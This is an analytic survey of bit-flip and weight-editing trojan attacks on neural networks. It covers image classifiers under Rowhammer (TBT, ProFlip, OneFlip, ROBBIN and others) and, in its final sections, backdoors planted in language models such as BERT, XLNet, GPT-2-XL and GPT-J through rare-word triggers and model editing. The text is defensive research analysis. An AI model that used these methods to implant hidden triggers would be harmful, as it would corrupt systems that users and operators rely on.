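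Let k(δ) be the smallest number of flips that makes a trigger δ work. An attacker who has fixed the trigger δ₀ needs k(δ₀) flips. An attacker who can choose the trigger needs only the minimum of k(δ) over all allowed triggers, which cannot be larger than k(δ₀) because δ₀ is one of them.

*TBT* provides some evidence that a badly placed trigger makes the altered weights compromise between attack success and clean accuracy, lowering both. Rakin and colleagues tested their trigger in different parts of the image. For one target class of ResNet-18, a square in the bottom right corner succeeded 84.94% of the time and left a clean accuracy of 81.88%. In the top left corner, it succeeded 96.44% of the time and left a clean accuracy of 90.40%.

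Bai and colleagues compared optimising the trigger first and the bit flips afterwards with optimising both together, adjusting the two-stage version so that clean accuracy was similar. On ResNet-18 with ImageNet, the joint approach raised the attack success rate from 89.2% to 95.2%. On the same type of network with CIFAR-10, it raised the rate only from 93.2% to 94.1%. Because these figures compare success rates rather than numbers of flips, they support the argument about flips indirectly.

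The joint problem is hard to solve exactly. An 8-bit ResNet-18 has about 88 million weight bits, and there are roughly 10^73 ways to choose ten of them. Gradient methods, which improve a solution in small steps, do not apply directly, because a bit has no values between 0 and 1. Bai and colleagues get around this by letting each of the n bits θᵢ take any value from 0 to 1 and adding the condition

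Σᵢ (θᵢ − ½)² = n/4.

No term in this sum can exceed ¼, so the total reaches n/4 only if every θᵢ is exactly 0 or 1. The search can then pass through intermediate values before reaching a valid set of bits. It is not guaranteed to find the best possible answer, and a different method may need fewer flips, so defenders should not treat a published flip count as the minimum an attack requires.

### From hundreds of flips to about a dozen

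Targeted Bit Trojan (TBT) ranks the victim network's features by their influence on the target class and computes a small square trigger that drives the most influential ones to high values. It then adjusts the last-layer weights that connect those features to the target class. On VGG-16 with CIFAR-10, TBT changed 150 weights, while an earlier trojan method that partly retrained the network changed 5,120. Both attacks succeeded about 93% of the time, but clean accuracy was slightly lower with TBT, at 86.34% against 88.16%.

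Papers give different flip counts for TBT, and the original paper itself gives two. Its abstract reports a 92% success rate with 84 flips in an 8-bit ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, but clean accuracy fell from 91.9% to 82.28%, a loss that a routine test would reveal. With 413 flips, clean accuracy was 89.09% and the attack success rate was 93.23%. *ProFlip* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2021) used this second result to compare TBT with its own attack. Bai and colleagues ran the published TBT code on their own ResNet-18 and counted 540 flips. Li and colleagues adapted TBT to 32-bit weights and needed about 2,051. All four counts are for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, but they come from different trained models, number formats and targets for clean accuracy.

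ProFlip reduced the number of bit flips by changing one stored number at a time, choosing the one expected to have the largest effect, and stopping once the attack success rate reached a set level. TBT instead fixes in advance how many weights to adjust, then makes however many flips the new values require. On an 8-bit ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10, ProFlip needed 12 flips in two stored numbers. The attack success rate was 97.9%, and clean accuracy fell from 93.1% to 90.3%. Across four combinations of network and dataset, ProFlip needed on average about 32 times fewer flips than TBT.

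The number of flips depends on the success rate at which the attacker stops and on the target class. On ResNet-18 with ImageNet, ProFlip used 15 flips for a success rate of 94.3% and 19 for 97.4%. In the CIFAR-10 network, the easiest class took 4 flips and the hardest took 12. For one class, clean accuracy fell by more than six points to 86.7%, which is not very stealthy, so an average over all classes would describe the threat better than a single example.

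ProFlip also looks for useful changes outside the last layer. *Aegis* (2023), a paper on defending against such attacks, reports that TBT flips bits only in the final layer, while ProFlip can flip bits in any layer. In two VGG-16 networks, Chen and colleagues found that the most sensitive parameters were biases in a late convolutional layer. A bias is a constant that a unit adds to its weighted sum. One of these networks reads house numbers from the SVHN collection of street photographs. On that task, TBT had a success rate of 73.8% and lowered clean accuracy by 25.7 percentage points, while ProFlip reached 94.5% with 20 flips and lowered clean accuracy by 3.3 points. A defence that guards only the last layer's weights would miss changes to these biases.

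Keeping the training data secret gives little protection against either attack, because the attacker needs only some ordinary images of the right kind, which need not come from the victim's training set. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues gave ProFlip only 64 images, and the attack succeeded on 95.7% of unseen test images.

### Hiding the trigger

TBT and ProFlip both use a square trigger that covers about a tenth of the picture. A person can see it at once, and a simple program can detect it. Bai and colleagues trained a linear classifier on heatmaps that show which parts of a picture influenced the network's answer, and it distinguished TBT's triggered ImageNet pictures from clean ones with 98.0% success.

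Making the trigger square partly transparent weakens the attack. On ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10, TBT's success rate fell from 90.2% to 56.6%, and the altered network's clean accuracy fell from 87.5% to 71.4%. Because the trigger's signal was fainter, the attack relied more on the altered weights, which compensated poorly.

Bai and colleagues' attack, HPT, spreads the trigger over the whole image. It adds faint noise that changes each pixel's brightness by at most 4% of the full range. It also moves pixels slightly, so that each point in the new image takes its value from a nearby point in the original. Neighbouring points move by similar amounts, which avoids visible tears. The attacker computes the noise and movements once and applies them to any image.

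The attack solves for the noise, the movements and the bit flips together. It builds on an earlier attack that has no trigger and makes a network misclassify one particular sample. *Targeted Attack Against Deep Neural Networks via Flipping Limited Weight Bits* (Bai et al., 2021) presents that earlier attack and treats the choice of bits as an integer-programming problem, a search in which the unknowns must be whole numbers. Aegis describes the earlier attack as stealthier than TBT and ProFlip because nothing in the input looks unusual, but the attacker cannot use it on other pictures later.

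HPT needed 12 bit flips on ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10, reaching an attack success rate of 94.1% while clean accuracy fell from 94.8% to 94.7%. On ResNet-18 with ImageNet, 10 flips gave a success rate of 95.2% and lowered clean accuracy from 69.5% to 68.6%. The attack was weaker on the house-number dataset, where 26 flips gave a success rate of only 78.0%.

To measure how well the trigger was hidden, Bai and colleagues showed 15 people original pictures and their triggered versions, and asked them to rate how hard the changes were to see, from 1 to 5 (hardest). They used 30 originals, ten from each of three image collections, and five attacks, which gave 2,250 ratings. HPT averaged 4.0. The best competing trigger scored 2.7, while TBT scored 2.4 with its transparent square and 1.0 with its ordinary one.

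The second measure was the mean squared error, the average squared difference between original and triggered pixel values on a scale from 0 to 255. HPT averaged 97.1, or a typical difference of about ten brightness levels, and the next best attack averaged 124.4. This error is only a rough guide to visibility, because shifting a detailed photograph by one pixel can produce a large error that nobody would notice. The ratings are better evidence, even with only 15 people, and having the originals present probably made the triggers easier to spot than in ordinary use.

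This trigger stops working if it is too faint. When Bai and colleagues reduced the noise limit from 4% to 2% of the brightness range, the attack success rate fell from 94.1% to 35.5%. At 1% it was 10.4%, about what would be expected by chance with ten classes.

The triggers an attacker can use also depend on how the application receives its images. An attacker can print a square and stick it on an object in front of a camera. A pattern that moves pixels across the whole image is much harder to use against a camera, because the attacker would have to alter the image after it is taken. Such hidden triggers are therefore a greater concern for services that accept uploaded files than for a car's camera.

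### One flip

OneFlip reverses TBT's order of work. Li and colleagues first choose a last-layer weight that a single flip can make unusually large without harming clean accuracy. They then compute a trigger that raises the feature attached to it. Their trigger blends a pattern Δ into the picture x:

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ.

The mask m sets how much of the original picture the pattern replaces at each pixel. The search rewards a high value of the chosen feature and penalises a strong mask. If the attacker relaxes the penalty, the feature's value rises further, but the pattern becomes easier to see.

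OneFlip works on full-precision networks, which store each weight as a 32-bit floating-point number. On ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10, its attack success rate was 99.96%, and clean accuracy fell by 0.01 percentage points from 87.45%. On a vision transformer with ImageNet, the success rate was 99.33%, and clean accuracy fell by 0.003 points from 81.07%. The low initial accuracy of some of the networks does not seem to explain the attack's success, because it worked just as well on more accurate versions, including a ResNet-18 with 94.46% clean accuracy, where it succeeded 99.93% of the time.

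A defender cannot stop this attack by protecting a few weights. In the CIFAR-10 network, 789 of the 5,120 last-layer weights had a bit pattern that a single flip could exploit, with at least 69 for every class. Some would fail the later test for clean accuracy, but the attacker needs only one. Blocking one known trigger would not end the attack either, because an attacker can prepare several pairs of weights and triggers and switch between them, according to Li and colleagues.

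The attacker prepares the attack elsewhere on a copy of the model, so the preparation leaves no trace on the victim's machine. It took about 24 minutes for the CIFAR-10 network and three days for the ImageNet one on a data-centre graphics processor. Li and colleagues also flipped bits in real DDR3 and DDR4 memory, and they report that an attacker who adapts can still find working pairs after the victim retrains the network.

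*One-bit Flip is All You Need* (2023) had already claimed success with a single flip, but its attack targets one chosen sample and uses no trigger. According to Li and colleagues, the attacker also has to take part in training and prepare the network for the later flip. OneFlip starts from a network that its owner trained normally, and its trigger works on any picture.

Three members of the OneFlip team extended the result to quantised networks. In *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip*, Li, Luo and Zeng (2025) presented SOLEFLIP and tested it on CIFAR-10, SVHN and ImageNet with several kinds of network, including a vision transformer. One flip gave an average attack success rate of 98.9% and a best result of 99.9%, with an average loss of clean accuracy of 0.0%. A flip can move an 8-bit weight by at most 128 steps, but SOLEFLIP shows that this limit does not prevent one-bit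 trojans. In the worked example, too, the weight only had to double, and the trigger supplied the rest of the effect.

### What the trigger does without the flip

The trigger might have fooled the original network too, so a high attack success rate does not prove that the altered weights caused it. Li and colleagues tested this with an ablation, in which they removed one part of OneFlip at a time and measured the attack success rate. They also computed a different pattern for each target class, designed to work on the unaltered network across many images. The table gives the attack success rate in each case.

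| Images and network | OneFlip's trigger alone | Flip alone | Trigger and flip | Pattern designed for the unaltered network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 14.26% | 10.24% | 99.96% | 44.15% |
| Traffic signs, VGG-16 | 4.57% | 3.27% | 99.35% | 28.54% |
| CIFAR-100, PreAct-ResNet-18 | 1.36% | 1.27% | 99.93% | 34.38% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B-16 | 0.65% | 0.11% | 99.33% | 56.28% |

With the flip alone, the network chose the target class about as often as chance would predict. The rate was 10.24% on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, close to the share of test pictures that belong to the target. It was close to 1% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, and close to 0.1% on ImageNet, which has a thousand. OneFlip's trigger without the flip produced the target class only slightly more often.

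Li and colleagues say they averaged the figures for each part alone over all the weights that passed their test for clean accuracy. But the combined figures are identical to their main results, which include only pairs of weights and triggers that also worked on the attacker's own images. The pairs they kept may have had stronger triggers than the average pair, so the trigger-only rates could be somewhat too low for them. This could hardly explain a gap of more than 85 points.

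The last column gives a fairer estimate of what an attacker could achieve without any flip. OneFlip's trigger is weak on its own partly because Li and colleagues designed it to raise one feature, not to fool the original network. An attacker who cannot change the weights would design the pattern differently and, on these figures, would succeed 28% to 56% of the time. Both methods used the same 1,024 images, but the comparison sets no common limit on how visible their patterns may be.

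In other attacks, the trigger contributes much more to the attack's success. Chen and colleagues measured ProFlip's success rate after generating the trigger but before flipping any bits. Bai and colleagues optimised HPT's noise and pixel movements for a network with unchanged weights.

| Attack | Images and network | Trigger alone | Bits flipped | Trigger and flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProFlip | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 50.96% | 12 | 97.9% |
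| ProFlip | CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 84.63% | 16 | 94.8% |
| ProFlip | SVHN, VGG-16 | 83.46% | 20 | 94.5% |
| ProFlip | ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 44.22% | 15 | 94.3% |
| HPT | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 90.9% | 12 | 94.1% |
| HPT | CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 87.0% | 6 | 91.1% |
| HPT | SVHN, VGG-16 | 64.7% | 26 | 78.0% |
| HPT | ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 70.5% | 10 | 95.2% |

On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, HPT's 12 bit flips raised the success rate by only 3.2 percentage points, so an attacker who could already submit altered images would gain very little from attacking the memory as well. On ImageNet, however, 10 flips raised the success rate by 24.7 points.

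A larger trigger succeeds more often on its own, so the attack generally needs fewer flips. Chen and colleagues varied the size of ProFlip's square trigger on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18. When the square covered 6.25% of the picture, the trigger alone succeeded 25.65% of the time, and the attack needed 42 flips to reach 91.13%. When it covered 11.82%, the trigger alone succeeded 66.3% of the time, and 3 flips were enough to reach 96.6%. The relation is not perfectly regular, since two sizes in between needed 8 and 12 flips. An attacker can therefore report a very low flip count by using a bigger trigger.

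The trigger-only rate measures the risk that remains even if a defender protects the weights perfectly. If an operator had detected ProFlip's changes to the CIFAR-10 VGG-16 network and restored every bit, the trigger would still have fooled the network 84.63% of the time, only about ten percentage points less than before the repair. Restoring the single bit that OneFlip changed would have reduced its trigger's success rate from near-certain to roughly chance.

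The trigger's success rate without bit flips has to be measured on the same network and with the same kind of trigger as the full attack. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the trigger alone succeeded 44.15% of the time in Li and colleagues' experiment and 90.9% in Bai and colleagues'. The two networks had different clean accuracies, and Bai and colleagues' trigger could move pixels as well as change their brightness.

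Every reported attack success rate needs a trigger-only baseline for comparison. Anyone with a trusted copy of the model can measure this baseline by running the triggered inputs through that copy.

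## How reliably does the attack work on real machines?

An attacker can use a copy of the model to work out which bits to change, but then has to make the victim's memory change exactly those bits. Many published success rates leave out this second step. TBT and ProFlip changed the bits in software and tested the altered network, so their figures assume that exactly the intended bits flip.

In *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models*, Tol, Islam and colleagues (2023) tested how much of such a plan can be carried out in physical memory. They mapped the memory cells that Rowhammer could flip on their own hardware, then measured the attack success rate of several methods twice, once with every planned flip made in software and once with only the flips that matched a cell on the map. The table compares TBT with their own method, Don't Knock, on 8-bit networks.

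| Images and network | Method | Planned flips | Success in software | Flips the memory allows | Success with those flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | TBT | 44 | 95.43% | 1 | 4.71% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | Don't Knock | 10 | 94.62% | 10 | 92.67% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | TBT | 95 | 88.82% | 1 | 48.12% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Don't Knock | 99 | 95.26% | 99 | 93.30% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | TBT | 543 | 99.98% | 1 | 0.10% |
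| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Don't Knock | 1,475 | 98.22% | 1,475 | 96.20% |

TBT changes only the last layer, so its bit flips fall on one page of memory, and the researchers found no page with several weak cells in the right places. They kept only the most influential flip. The attack's success rate on ResNet-18 was then 48.12%, which may be mostly due to the trigger. Don't Knock spreads its flips over the whole network, with at most one per page, and nearly all of them could be matched to a weak cell.

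Tol and colleagues also carried out the complete attack on a desktop computer with an Intel Core i9-9900K processor and DDR4 memory, and describe it as the first trojan of this kind on real hardware. Flipping ten bits gave a ResNet-20 an attack success rate of 92.67% and lowered its clean accuracy from 91.78% to 89.04%. The paper's introduction gives higher figures for the physical attack, over 94% success and 91% accuracy, but these match the software results, and the abstract gives the lower figures.

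### Why memory rarely follows the plan

Rowhammer flips few memory cells. Tol and colleagues found 381,962 that flipped in 128 megabytes of DDR3 memory, or 0.036% of the total. To change a particular bit of a weight, the attacker needs a memory page with a cell that flips at that position. The cell must also flip in the required direction, either from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0.

Suppose that a page has S bits, of which n can flip, and that the attacker can choose among N pages. The chance that at least one page has weak cells at all k wanted positions is roughly

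1 − (1 − (n/S)^k)^N.

With S = 32,768, N = 32,768 and n = 34, Tol and colleagues put this chance at almost 100% for one bit, 3% for two and 0.003% for three. These estimates are generous, because the average page in that memory had about 12 flippable cells, not 34, and the calculation ignores the direction of the flips. Using 12 cells lowers the chance for two bits to about 0.4%.

The number of memory cells an attacker can flip varies widely between chips. Six DDR4 chips that Tol and colleagues tested averaged between 2 and 109 flippable cells per page, and fourteen DDR3 chips from earlier research had between 1 and 29. The positions of these cells also differ, so an attacker has to plan the flips around the victim's own memory.

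A memory page with a weak cell where the attacker needs one usually has other weak cells, and Rowhammer may flip those as well. In the physical attack, each target page received about four unwanted flips. Tol and colleagues report that these did little harm because the weights were 8-bit integers. In a network with 32-bit floating-point weights, one unwanted flip in the exponent can make a weight enormous.

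### OneFlip on three memory modules

OneFlip seems well suited to these limits because it needs only one flip and can choose among many weights. Li and colleagues found 22,918 flippable cells on two machines, one with DDR3 and one with DDR4. Of these, 11,660 flip from 0 to 1, as OneFlip requires. If those 11,660 cells are spread evenly over the positions in a page and divided equally between the machines, a given target bit has about a 16% chance of matching a flippable cell on one machine. The CIFAR-10 network has at least 69 candidate weights for every class, so at least one match is almost certain.

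However, the paper describes these physical flips separately from the model scores. It does not say that the 99.96% success rate on CIFAR-10 was measured on networks corrupted in memory, where unwanted flips would have affected the result.

Roy and colleagues retested OneFlip with the unwanted flips included. They tested three 8 GB DDR4 modules, one at a time, in a desktop computer with an Intel Core i7-8700 processor. They examined about 262,000 pages (roughly 1 GB) on each module, and between 7.1% and 60.9% of those pages had flippable cells, depending on the module. The networks were 32-bit versions of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, with clean accuracies of 90.21% and 93.34% before the attack.

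| Module | Pages that can flip | ResNet-20: attack success | ResNet-20: clean accuracy | VGG-16: attack success | VGG-16: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | 7.1% | good, no exact figure | good, no exact figure | 77.3% | 75.2% |
| Micron | 36.7% | 83.2% | 77.7% | 85.6% | 52.5% |
| Samsung | 60.9% | 66.7% | 64.2% | 70.1% | 66.7% |

On the most fault-prone module, ResNet-20 lost 26 points of clean accuracy, which any routine test would reveal. Roy and colleagues blame unwanted flips in sign and exponent bits. Their explanation for the greater damage to VGG-16, that each page holds more weights from a larger model, cannot be right, because a 4-kilobyte page holds 1,024 32-bit weights whatever the network's size. VGG-16 lost the most accuracy on the Micron module, although a Samsung module had the most weak pages, so the damage evidently depends on where the unwanted flips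 fall as well as on how common weak cells are.

The team behind ROBBIN, a competing attack, made this comparison and had an interest in showing OneFlip's weaknesses. For every attack, they used a square trigger of the same size in the same corner of the picture. OneFlip normally computes a faint pattern without a fixed position, so the square may have put it at a disadvantage. Li and colleagues also did not use ResNet-20 in their own OneFlip experiments. The retest shows that an attack with near-perfect results in software can fail badly in memory, but it does not establish how well OneFlip would do if Li and colleagues ran it themselves.

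Roy and colleagues also retested Don't Knock on 8-bit networks. On ResNet-20, the attack succeeded 83.1% to 87.0% of the time, and clean accuracy averaged 80.4%. On VGG-16, clean accuracy stayed near 92%, but the attack succeeded only about 63% of the time, compared with the 90.85% that Tol and colleagues had reported for their VGG-16.

### Attacks planned around the victim's memory

ROBBIN accounts for the unwanted flips when planning the attack. The attacker uses a map of the victim's memory to predict every bit that will flip on a page, then tests them all together on a copy of the model. In physical tests, the attack success rate was close to 90% or higher for both networks on all three modules. A version that ignored the unwanted flips could not exceed 50% without losing accuracy on clean inputs.

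ROBBIN needs many more flips than OneFlip to achieve this consistency. It flipped 70 to 86 bits in the 8-bit ResNet-20 and 201 to 434 in the 8-bit VGG-16. Clean accuracy fell by about five points on ResNet-20 and about two on the 8-bit VGG-16. On the Micron module, ROBBIN succeeded 90% of the time with the 32-bit ResNet-20 and 95% with the 8-bit one, but the trigger alone succeeded 49% and 62% of the time, so the flips added 41 and 33 points.

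Roy and colleagues report that ROBBIN achieved an attack success rate of 97.7% on an 8-bit ResNet-50 with ImageNet, while clean accuracy fell from 88.8% to 84.9%. They do not say whether the clean accuracy figures are top-1, which counts only the highest-scoring label, or top-5, which accepts the correct label anywhere among the five highest. Tol and colleagues' ResNet-50 started at a top-1 accuracy of 76.13%. The much higher starting point of 88.8% suggests that Roy and colleagues used top-5 accuracy or a different selection of images, so their ImageNet figures should not be compared with other papers' top-1 results.

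ROBBIN and Don't Knock both assume that the attacker knows all the weights. Wang, Tang and colleagues relaxed this assumption in *Tossing in the Dark* with an attack called Groan. It targets models made of a public encoder, which turns an image into features, and a private decoder, which turns the features into an answer. This arrangement is common because training a large encoder is expensive. The attack is gray-box, meaning the attacker has partial knowledge of the model: they know the encoder's weights, but can only send inputs to the complete model and read the predicted labels.

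In the Groan attack, the attacker queries the model, uses the answers to train a substitute for its decoder, and plans the bit flips with that substitute. The researchers sent 3,000 queries to each CIFAR-10 model and 15,000 to each ImageNet model, then flipped bits of the encoder in DDR4 memory. Across six networks, the attack averaged 48 flips and an 89.9% success rate, and lowered clean accuracy by about three points. The largest network, a vision transformer with 632 million parameters, took 136 flips.

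The attack's success depended heavily on the choice of queries. With all 3,000 queries chosen at random, the attack on AlexNet, an older image network, succeeded 95.7% of the time on the substitute but only 62.14% on the real model, whose clean accuracy fell from 87.70% to 77.10%. An attacker who cannot see the whole model may therefore visibly damage it while expecting the trojan to stay hidden. Groan avoided this by concentrating its queries on inputs the substitute was unsure about, and the attack then succeeded 89.27% of the time on the real model.

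All of these attacks targeted memory that the CPU manages. *BridgeHammer* extended the threat to a graphics processor that shares main memory with the CPU. Wang and colleagues planned the trojans with ROBBIN's method and tested them on one Intel Core i7-8700 with integrated graphics. The attack success rate averaged 88.9% across six configurations, which combined three networks with two number formats, all with CIFAR-10. They report that every target page reached its intended place in memory and every planned bit flip occurred.

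Clean accuracy fell by six points on average and eleven at worst. The results for the 8-bit ResNet-50 match ROBBIN's to one decimal place, with clean accuracy falling from 90.9% to 87.3% and an attack success rate of 84.4%. *BridgeHammer*'s three authors also worked on ROBBIN, and the same flips in the same network should give the same scores. *BridgeHammer* supports the claim that faults in shared memory affect the graphics processor's answers, but it adds little independent evidence about how well the trojans work.

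| Attack | Images and network | Bits flipped | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't Knock | CIFAR-10, ResNet-20, 8-bit | 10 | 91.78% | 89.04% | 92.67% |
| Groan | CIFAR-10, VGG-16, 8-bit | 14 | 88.35% | 84.51% | 91.44% |
| Groan | ImageNet, ViT-H, 8-bit | 136 | 79.93% | 76.04% | 91.60% |
| ROBBIN | CIFAR-10, ResNet-20, 8-bit | 70–86 | 90.73% | 85.4% on average | about 90% |
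| BridgeHammer | CIFAR-10, VGG-16, 8-bit | 319 | 92.0% | 91.5% | 90.1% |
| BridgeHammer | CIFAR-10, ResNet-50, 32-bit | 1,701 | 96.1% | 85.1% | 88.7% |

Clean accuracy usually falls far more in these attacks than in the best software results. OneFlip's reported losses were 0.16 percentage points or less, but a defender who regularly tests the running model has a reasonable chance of noticing a loss of three to eleven points.

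### What the attacker must have

The attacker must have the weights of the model or a closely related one, run a program on the machine hosting the model, know details of that machine's memory, and be able to submit inputs containing the trigger.

If a company serves an unmodified public model, attackers can get its weights. Groan shows that a private decoder on a public encoder is only partial protection, although an operator who limits or monitors queries can make the substitute harder to train. Training the whole model further leaves the attacker less certain. Li and colleagues retrained their CIFAR-10 network briefly and then tried the prepared combinations of weight and trigger, allowing for other bits of the same weight. The average success rate was about 13%, close to chance, but the best combination succeeded 99.9% of the time. An attacker who cannot see the new weights has to flip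 bits in the live model to find that combination.

Running a program on the same physical machine may not be enough either. In *Don't Knock*, *Groan* and *BridgeHammer*, the attacker can also read the victim's model file, and the attacker's and victim's programs share one copy of it in memory. Customers who rent separate virtual machines do not normally share files this way. Tol and colleagues cite earlier Rowhammer attacks that crossed the boundary between virtual machines, but their own attack relies on the shared copy. Denying other users access to the model file should therefore obstruct these three attacks as tested.

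*BridgeHammer*'s attacker must also be able to pause the victim's process, once to arrange the memory and once to flip the bits. Without a pause, the process would move on to the next step within 64 to 296 microseconds, but Tol and colleagues needed about 400 milliseconds to work on a single row. Wang and colleagues assume the attacker can pause the process. On Linux, a program can normally pause another only if both run under the same user account or the first has administrator rights.

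Someone with that permission usually has simpler options. An attacker using the service's own account can often overwrite the model file, or restart the service with altered weights, and an administrator can easily do either. Rowhammer still has the advantage of leaving the file unchanged, and it might be useful where the account can only read the file and security settings stop programs from accessing each other's memory. But in an ordinary installation, *BridgeHammer*'s attacker already has enough access that Rowhammer is hardly worth the trouble.

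Mapping a machine's vulnerable memory cells takes time. Tol and colleagues spent 94 minutes mapping 128 megabytes, and the map applies only to that memory. According to Wang and colleagues in the Groan paper, the memory controller scrambles data using a value that changes at every reboot, so the direction in which a cell flips is fixed only until then. Li and colleagues found that the same cells remained vulnerable after reboots, which is compatible with a change of direction. A reboot could therefore make part of the map out of date, but an attacker who still has access can make a new one. A service that often moves between machines is a harder target than one that stays on the same hardware for months.

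An attacker can easily submit triggered inputs if the service accepts uploaded images. However, the trigger in Don't Knock, Groan and ROBBIN was a square covering about a tenth of the picture, which a person reviewing the uploads would notice. The nearly invisible triggers described earlier come from experiments that changed the weights in software. A faint trigger generally requires the altered weights to have a larger effect, so the physical results do not show that an attacker could use a nearly invisible trigger on a real machine and still succeed 90% of the time.

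### How serious is the practical risk?

In their discussion of ethics, Li and colleagues conclude that "the practical risk remains low" because many companies keep their models confidential and an attacker may have difficulty getting a program onto the same physical machine as the model. The paper's main text calls the one-bit attack "significantly more practical" than earlier ones, which is consistent with a low risk because the attack can be much easier than before and still be difficult.

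Other work weakens the first reason more than the second. Groan succeeds without the private part of the model, so keeping that part secret protects a company only if it also keeps its encoder private. ROBBIN achieved consistent results across three memory modules with very different faults, and *BridgeHammer* extended the attack to integrated graphics processors. These advances address the engineering problems, but all three attacks require a program already running beside the victim's model. None of the experiments tested how an outsider would get a program into that position on a commercial cloud.

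The risk depends heavily on how an organisation runs its models. It is low where the machine runs no untrusted programs, even if the model is public. It is higher for a well-known public model that runs for months on a machine where strangers can also run programs and read the model file. The published attacks took experts weeks or months to develop, but their code is now public, so future attackers will probably need less skill.

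None of these five papers reports a trojan of this kind outside a laboratory. This is weak evidence that no such attack has happened, because the papers are experimental studies, not surveys of incidents. A victim could also easily miss an attack, because reloading the model erases the altered weights.

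## Have such trojans been shown in language models?

Researchers have built language-model trojans that need both a trigger in the text and a change to the weights, but they changed the weights in software. In *TrojBits* (2023), Al Ghanim, Santriaji and colleagues attacked versions of the language models BERT and XLNet trained to sort texts into categories. The triggers were rare words such as "cf". In XLNet, flipping 90 bits changed 64 of about 116 million weights, and the model then classified every world news article containing a trigger as sport.

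That was their best result. The other models and tasks took more flips:

| Model and task | Weights changed | Bits flipped | Trigger alone | Trigger and flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLNet, news topics | 64 | 90 | 1.87% | 100% |
| BERT, film reviews | 64 | 141 | 7.01% | 94.63% |
| XLNet large, film reviews | 128 | 233 | 4.21% | 100% |
| BERT, news topics | 128 | 429 | 6.72% | 94.78% |
| BERT, offensive language | 192 | 504 | 7.58% | 95% |

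The trigger alone rarely changed the answer, so the flips account for almost all of the effect. The way these models read text kept clean accuracy from falling.

### Triggers made of words

A tokeniser splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 tokens, each with its own row of 768 numbers in a table called the embedding layer. The model calculates with the rows for the tokens in the text. TrojBits changes only the rows for its trigger words. A text without those words never uses the altered rows, so testing the model on ordinary texts cannot reveal the change.

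Words are harder to optimise than pixels. An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter, see whether the target's score rises and continue in the same direction. There is nothing halfway between two words, and tokens with neighbouring numbers may have unrelated meanings. The gradient shows which changes to the 768 numbers would help, but the result almost never matches the row of a real word. Trying every possibility is hopeless too. *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models* (2025) gives the number of possible triggers of up to S tokens, from a vocabulary of V, as

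V + V² + … + V^S.

With 30,000 tokens and triggers of up to three, that is about 27 trillion.

Attackers therefore usually pick a rare word in advance and adapt the weights to it. They can't first choose a convenient weight and then compute a matching trigger, as in OneFlip. TrojBits partly gets around this limit by changing rows of the embedding layer, which are themselves weights. Changing the row for a rare word such as "cf" has much the same effect as designing a new input for the rest of the model.

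Instead of a rare word, a trigger can be a sentence structure, a writing style or, in *MetaBackdoor* (2026), the length of the input, which leaves no suspicious word to find. However, such triggers can also affect the unaltered model. When Al Ghanim and colleagues reproduced TrojText, an earlier attack that uses sentence structure, the trigger alone succeeded 78.66% of the time on BERT's offensive-language task. Flipping 740 bits added only 14 percentage points.

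Al Ghanim and colleagues call their attack hardware-aware because the changed weights for each trigger word sit side by side in 64 bytes, the amount a processor moves between its cache and main memory at once. This grouping is a serious obstacle for Rowhammer, because the XLNet attack has to flip 90 of the 512 bits in those 64 bytes. The most vulnerable DDR4 chip that Tol and colleagues tested had on average 109 flippable cells per page, or fewer than two per 512 bits. The attack would fail on memory like that, and Al Ghanim and colleagues report no physical flips.

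### Editing the file

An attacker who can write to the model file can change as many weights as necessary. *BadEdit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) implanted triggers in two text-generating models, GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion). It adapted model editing, which developers use to correct single facts without retraining.

Each block of such a model contains a small two-layer network, and model editing treats one of the network's matrices, W, as a memory. The text so far produces a vector k, the key, which W turns into a value v = Wk. For the phrase "the CEO of Apple", the value leads the model to output "Tim Cook". To change the fact, an editor adjusts W so that the same key produces a different value.

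A trigger has no single key, because the words around it change its vector. The BadEdit attacker therefore takes 15 short examples, inserts the trigger at a random place in each and records the resulting keys K_b. For every key, the attacker works out a value that would make the model give the desired answer, and collects these values in V_b. The edit is the change Δ that minimises

‖(W + Δ)K − V‖ + ‖(W + Δ)K_b − V_b‖,

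where K and V stand for what the model already knows. The term on the left protects that knowledge, and the one on the right ties the trigger to the attacker's answer, much as in the joint objective for images. In practice the researchers solve an approximate version with a formula, for three neighbouring blocks, and include clean copies of the examples to limit the damage.

When the trigger "tq" was present, both edited models labelled every film review negative and named Hungarian as a person's mother tongue more than 99.8% of the time, whoever the question was about. Without the edit, the trigger produced these answers in less than 0.5% of cases. When the prompt included a few solved examples, the edit lowered GPT-2-XL's accuracy on film reviews without the trigger from 86.12% to 86.08%. After further training on a complete clean dataset, the trigger still worked at least 85% of the time.

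In BadEdit, the attacker uploads the edited model to a public repository for others to download. The edit changes about 31 million weights in GPT-2-XL and 200 million in GPT-J, far too many to change through memory faults. Both models are also very weak by current standards, so these results are now mainly of historical interest.

Later work made much smaller edits to newer models. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) tested 18 models with up to 31.3 billion parameters. Changing about 0.0002% of Phi-2's 2.78 billion parameters (between five and six thousand numbers) made the model print a short marker word in response to a trigger. The edit took less than six minutes. On eight reference prompts, the edited model's most likely next word was always the same as the original's. But Tanveer counted a success when the marker appeared in a single generated answer, so the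 experiment does not show how often the attack works across different prompts. In other tests, the models produced text in the format of a request to an external tool. Whether such a request does harm depends on the software that receives it.

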